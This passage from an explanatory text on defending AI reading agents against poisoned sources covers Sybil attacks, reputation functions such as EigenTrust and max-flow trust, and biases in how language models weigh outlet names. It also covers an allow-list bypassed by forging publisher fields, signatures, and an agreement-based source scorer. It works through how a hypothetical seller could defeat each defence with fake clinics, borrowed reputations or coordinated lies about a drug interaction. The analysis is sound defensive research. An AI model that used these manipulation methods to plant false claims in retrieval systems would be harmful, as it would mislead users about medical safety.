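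Douceur's argument starts from what a participant can learn about strangers it meets only through messages. It can test them itself or rely on others who have already tested them. It might ask each stranger to solve a hard computational puzzle, on the theory that one computer can't do the work of many. Douceur shows that this test fails in two ways. A party with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 participants. And unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, a party can solve puzzles one after another, each under a new name, without limit.

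Relying on existing members to vouch for new ones makes fake identities even easier to create. Suppose a network admits anyone vouched for by ten members. Once a party controls ten identities, it can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Even a party with the weakest computer can gain many identities if honest members run their tests at different times. In a network with 1,000 honest members, it can present a different identity to each group of ten and obtain 1,000 / 10 = 100 identities, each vouched for by ten honest members.

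A defence is still possible under these results, but only if all participants have nearly equal resources and all test every identity at once. Douceur considers both conditions unrealistic at scale. He adds that many systems already depend on an unacknowledged authority. For example, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on the bodies that assign those addresses, and a change in how they assign them can undermine the network's security.

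The nearest equivalent for a reading agent is the domain name. A registrar ensures that each name has only one owner at a time, but one owner can hold fifty names. The fake clinics' separate domain names therefore aren't evidence that different people run them.

#### Cheng and Friedman's theorem

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. A reputation function is *symmetric* if it depends only on the pattern of endorsements, so that swapping the participants' names would swap their scores. It is *Sybil-proof* if nobody can improve their standing by creating extra identities. An agent that can't stop a seller from creating identities therefore can't rely on a symmetric score to keep the seller from benefiting from them.

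This is because the seller can copy the whole honest network, creating a fake site for every real one and making the fakes endorse one another exactly as the real sites do. The network then has two identical halves. A symmetric function can't distinguish them, so it must give the fake hospital the same score as the real one. The top row of the table above shows a small case, in which the two clinics mirror the hospital and the journal.

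An *asymmetric* reputation function measures trust from a particular starting point, such as a pre-trusted hospital or the agent's own experience. An attacker gains nothing by copying the network of endorsements, because no endorsement leads from the starting point to the copy.

Asymmetry makes a defence possible but doesn't guarantee one. EigenTrust with a pre-trusted hospital is asymmetric, yet clinic B still doubled clinic A's score. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which functions based on paths or flows of trust are Sybil-proof. Traupman describes a scheme by Feldman and colleagues that uses *maximum flow*, which treats each endorsement as a pipe of limited width. A site's score is the most trust that could flow to it from the starting point. If the only pipe from honest sites to the clinics has a width of 0.2, clinic A can't score more than 0.2, however many other clinics endorse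 it.

But clinic B, which receives its flow through clinic A, can also score 0.2. The seller can't raise either score by adding clinics, but each new clinic can have its own score. An agent that counted every site above 0.1 as one vote would still give the seller one vote per clinic. To be safe, the agent would have to limit the flow to the whole group or avoid counting votes. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for networks whose members do work for one another.

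### Cheating with a single identity

The seller can also exploit a good reputation without inventing a crowd, most easily by posting on a reputable host. Scores usually apply to a whole website, but many people can post on a university forum or a code-sharing site. The fraudsters in Aurascape's report used hacked government and university pages this way. A seller could also buy a lapsed domain that other sites still link to. Scoring each author or section separately would help, but each score would then be based on much less evidence.

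#### Building a record and spending it

A seller can build a reputation by publishing accurate information, then use it to make one chosen claim credible. Suppose the seller launches a herbal encyclopedia with 200 correct facts taken from botanical databases, then adds the claim that marrowleaf is safe with warfarin. If that claim is false, 200 of the 201 statements are still true, an accuracy of 99.5%. An agent that applied this figure to the marrowleaf claim would use a likelihood ratio of 0.995 / 0.005 = 199, which raises a 1% prior to 67%. The correct ratio is 1, because the seller would publish the claim whether or not it was true.

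The accuracy figure is correct, but it measures how truthful the seller was about facts such as the height of a shrub, where it had nothing to gain from lying. A
 record predicts whether a source's next statement will be true only if the source has the same reasons to be truthful about it. Language models have also made such records easy to produce, since they can turn a database into 200 readable pages.

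Ratings have the same weakness. In EigenTrust, a participant with 200 good downloads and one bad one still has a rating of 199. eBay, as Kamvar and colleagues described it, added up the ratings from the past six months. A seller couldn't rely indefinitely on an old record, but could still build a new one through small honest sales before making a large dishonest one. A better design would give most weight to a source's record on claims where it had a financial interest, though an agent would first have to know those interests.

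#### Starting afresh

A source that loses its reputation can return under another name. This helps whenever newcomers start with a better score than known liars, for instance if an agent treats unknown sites as average. Kamvar and colleagues therefore made it a design rule for EigenTrust that newcomers should get no advantage. A new participant starts with no trust from anyone, so a liar gains nothing by changing names. But an exposed liar can't fall below zero trust either, so it loses only the effort it put into the old name.

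### How language models use source names

Many agents have no explicit reputation scores. They show the model each source's name, and the model judges the source using what it learned in training. Schuster and colleagues found that models usually preferred government and newspaper sources, but that repetition could reverse this preference.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested real outlet names on twelve models, most of them small and all now superseded. The researchers gave each model two news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. If the name made no difference, each outlet should have been chosen about half the time. Several models instead strongly preferred some outlets over others, and those models largely agreed on which ones. The smallest models had weaker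 preferences.

Some preferences depended sensibly on the subject. When the models chose between research papers, they picked those labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health and 19% for computer vision. Others were hard to justify. Models reacted differently to a source's age depending on whether the prompt gave it in years or as a founding date, and some models preferred outlets with fewer followers.

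Khan and colleagues then tested models on real articles about 3,855 news events. For each event, a model chose among three stories, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names without changing the articles, the models' choices shifted with the names. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

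Instructions that named a goal worked better. When GPT-4.1-Nano chose among Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest seller 48% of the time by default and 70% of the time when told to focus on price. A model may find it easier to give a stated factor more weight than to ignore one it learned in training. If so, developers who want an agent to handle reputation well should tell it what evidence to look for instead of telling it to be unbiased.

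#### When the name made no difference

Lu and Zhang found no such preferences in their news forecaster. They attributed the same five planted articles to different publishers and measured how much the average forecast rose.

| Publisher named on the planted articles | Average rise in the forecast |
|---|---|
| Major wire services | 21.5 points |
| Obscure websites | 21.2 points |
| The outlets that appeared most often in the news collection | 21.4 points |

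The difference in tasks probably explains the contrast. Khan and colleagues asked about journalistic standards, which draws attention to the outlet, while the forecaster had to estimate the chance of an event. The forecaster also condensed the articles into bullet points first, and these may have left out the publishers' names. Zhu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since Gemini Deep Research was far more likely to adopt a claim from a prestigious institution when it had the whole document. The choice of model can't explain the contrast, because the forecaster ran on Qwen2.5-7B, which was among the models with stronger preferences in Khan and colleagues' tests.

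A model may be able to identify the more reliable of two outlets and still not use that information, so a developer can't assume that labeling a text with its source will protect the agent.

#### An allow-list and its bypass

Lu and Zhang therefore used software to limit the forecaster to articles from the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in the collection, out of about 10,600. Planted articles from obscure websites then had no effect, with an average change of −0.4 points. Accuracy without an attack stayed the same.

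When the same articles carried the names of permitted outlets, the full effect returned, with a rise of 21.3 points, and 77% of eligible forecasts flipped. The list was matched against a publisher field that came with each article, and whoever published the article could write anything in that field.

This bypass matters most for systems that take publishers' names from a dataset or from the text of a page. An agent that fetches a page can see which domain it came from, and the seller can't easily serve a page from a newspaper's address, but it can register a similar one. Khan and colleagues found that models linked a source's web and social media addresses to its brand mainly when they looked like the brand's name, and they warn that impersonators could exploit this. GPT-4.1-Nano also made the opposite error, preferring Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but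 only 53% under its real account name on X, @apfactcheck. Software that compares the exact address with a list avoids both errors.

### Signed provenance

Lu and Zhang conclude that a defence based on sources needs provenance that nobody can forge, and they mention signed feeds and verified domains. They didn't test either, but the mechanism behind digital signatures is well understood.

1. The publisher creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the other.
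2. When it releases a document, its software computes a short fingerprint of the text and signs the fingerprint with the private key.
3. The agent computes the fingerprint again and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If anyone has changed a single word, the check fails.

The agent must also verify that the public key belongs to the hospital and not to an impersonator. It might get the key from the hospital's domain or from a company that certifies keys. Either way, it depends on an authority, as Douceur's argument implies.

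A valid signature shows only that the holder of a certain key signed this exact text, whether or not the text is true. The marrowleaf seller can therefore put a valid signature on its account of the invented trial. As the table shows, checking signatures changes little for a seller who doesn't need to forge anything.

| What the seller does | What a signature check achieves |
|---|---|
| Puts a newspaper's name on its own article | Exposes the forgery, provided the agent expects that newspaper to sign |
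| Posts on a university's forum | May confirm only that the university's site published the text |
| Spends a good record on one lie | Confirms that the lie comes from the source with the good record |
| Returns under a new name | Accepts the new key as that of an unknown source |
| Runs ten fake clinics | Accepts ten valid keys |

In the third row, the check could even make the lie more persuasive. But signatures also make it harder for a source caught lying to protect its reputation by claiming that someone else used its name. They could also help an agent recognize copies. If it finds the same news agency's signature behind four articles, it can count them as one report. This works only if the outlets keep the signature when they edit the story.

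A missing signature is hard to interpret. Unless signing becomes common, an agent that rejects unsigned pages will lose many honest ones. But if it accepts them, the seller can leave the signature off.

### Scoring sources by how they agree

All these methods need outside information, such as a trusted starting point or a verified name. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, try to score sources using only the documents retrieved for one question. Their system, Truthful Text Summarization, drops low-scoring sources before it writes the answer. They want honest, careful writing to be the best way for a website to appear in AI summaries.

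1. To score a source, the system first summarises the other sources and splits the summary into separate claims. The source being scored has no influence on which claims it faces. In practice, the system divides the sources into two random halves and tests each half on the other's claims, which is cheaper.
2. A language model reads each source and records whether it supports or contradicts each claim or takes no position.
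3. The system compares the source with each of the others. It measures how often they take the same position on the same claim, then subtracts how often their positions match on two different claims.
4. It averages the results, removes every source below a threshold and writes the summary from the rest.

The subtraction in step 3 separates informed agreement from a habit of always giving the same answer. Suppose half the claims are true, and two honest pages support the true ones and contradict the false ones. They agree on every claim, so their agreement rate is 1. One page's position on a claim matches the other's position on a different claim about half the time, so their score is about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Two pages that contradict every claim also have an agreement rate of 1, but their positions always match across different claims too, so their score is 1 − 1 = 0.

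#### What the experiments found

The main tests used seven documents per question. Four were full and accurate, one was accurate but very short, and two gave the same wrong answer, one of which also contained a prompt injection. All steps ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that newer ones have replaced. On the Natural Questions dataset, an ordinary summary was right 25% of the time, compared with 39% for a summary limited to claims with majority support and 72% for Jiang and colleagues' system.

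These gains probably overstate what the method would achieve on the web. The researchers made all four full documents by rewording a single reference text, so the honest sources agreed because they were copies. The method's guarantees assume that sources don't copy one another. Jiang and colleagues suggest removing near-duplicates first, but Metales and colleagues' text matching missed every article that a language model had reworded.

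A small test with real web pages gave less clear results. On 43 questions, the system was right 66% of the time, compared with 46% for an ordinary summary. It gave the page with an added injection a low average score of 0.021, but the other false page averaged 0.047, just below the lowest honest page at 0.049.

#### What collusion does to the score

Jiang and colleagues also added four pages written to contradict every claim. A rule that rewarded agreement with the majority gave these pages the highest scores, about 0.93 to 0.94, and only 9.5% of the resulting summaries were right. The researchers' own system scored the four pages below 0.001, and 74% of its summaries were right.

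The colluding pages still lowered the honest pages' scores, from about 0.10 in the main test with the same question set to an average of about 0.03. That average is below the main test's threshold of 0.06. The researchers used a threshold of 0.01 for this test, but the operator of a real system wouldn't know in advance that it needed a lower one.

A seller has no reason to contradict everything. Its pages would tell one consistent story, supporting the claim that marrowleaf is safe and contradicting the reports of bleeding. The formula for the expected score of source i, compared with source j, shows what happens then:

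expected score = 2π(1 − π) · α_i α_j · η_i η_j

Here π is the share of claims that are true, and α is the chance that a source takes a position on a claim. η measures how informative a source is, as the chance that it supports a true claim minus the chance that it supports a false one. It is 1 for a perfectly honest source, 0 for one that ignores the truth and −1 for one that always reverses it. Two pages that always lie reward each other just as two honest pages do, because the product of their η values is also positive (−1 × −1 = 1).

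Suppose there are seven pages, half of the claims are true, and every page takes a position on every claim. The honest pages are always right, and the seller's are always wrong.

| Pages run by the seller | Expected score of an honest page | Expected score of a seller's page |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| 3 of 7 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 4 of 7 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 5 of 7 | −0.33 | 0.17 |

With five pages, the seller wins. With three, the seller's pages are still in the minority, but the honest pages average zero, so any positive threshold would tend to remove them too. Jiang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a source's peers are informative on average. Their method protects against lazy or indiscriminate agreement, but a coherent lie on enough pages can defeat the method much as it would defeat a vote.

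### The cost to new, small and dissenting sources

Every defence that starts by trusting established sources puts other sources at a disadvantage. In EigenTrust, a new site has no score until a trusted site endorses it, and it may not get an endorsement until someone reads it. An operator could have the agent read some unknown sites anyway, but an adversary's new sites would also be eligible.

Lu and Zhang's allow-list kept only the 2,000 most frequent of about 10,600 publishers, excluding 81%. This didn't reduce accuracy, but most of their questions came from prediction markets, and large outlets tend to cover the events that people bet on. The two hospitals that reported bleeding would probably be excluded from such a list. Publishing often is also a poor guide to reliability, so a list of this kind might let in the Pravda network's websites, for example.

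Jiang and colleagues' system penalises brevity, because a source that takes a position on fewer claims has a lower α and therefore a lower score. On Natural Questions, the short, accurate document averaged 0.039, compared with about 0.106 for the longer ones, and fell below the 0.06 threshold. A hospital's two-sentence warning could fall below the threshold for the same reason. The system doesn't penalise a source just for making a claim that no other source makes, because it treats the others' silence as taking no position.

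A source that openly contradicts the others fares worst. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that when ten sources assert one thing and one asserts the opposite, their method gives no reason to prefer the dissenter. Yet the first report of a side effect, such as bleeding, is in the same position. They suggest giving more weight to sources with a strong prior reputation, so that one official warning could outweigh ten blogs. That would help if a well-known hospital reported the side effect first, but not if a village doctor did.

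Charging for identities raises a similar problem. Traupman notes that an entry cost should be low enough not to discourage legitimate participants. Suppose a verified identity costs $50 and ten of them would earn the marrowleaf seller $10,000. The seller would pay the $500. Only a fee above $1,000 per identity would make the plan unprofitable, and many small clinics and patient groups couldn't afford that.

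An agent can reduce these problems by treating a low score as a reason to check a claim instead of a reason to delete it. If an unknown doctor reports bleeding, the agent can search for similar cases or tell the user that one unconfirmed report exists. The agent would also have to check claims from the seller's unknown clinics. That extra work is probably worthwhile for a drug interaction, where missing a true warning could be fatal.
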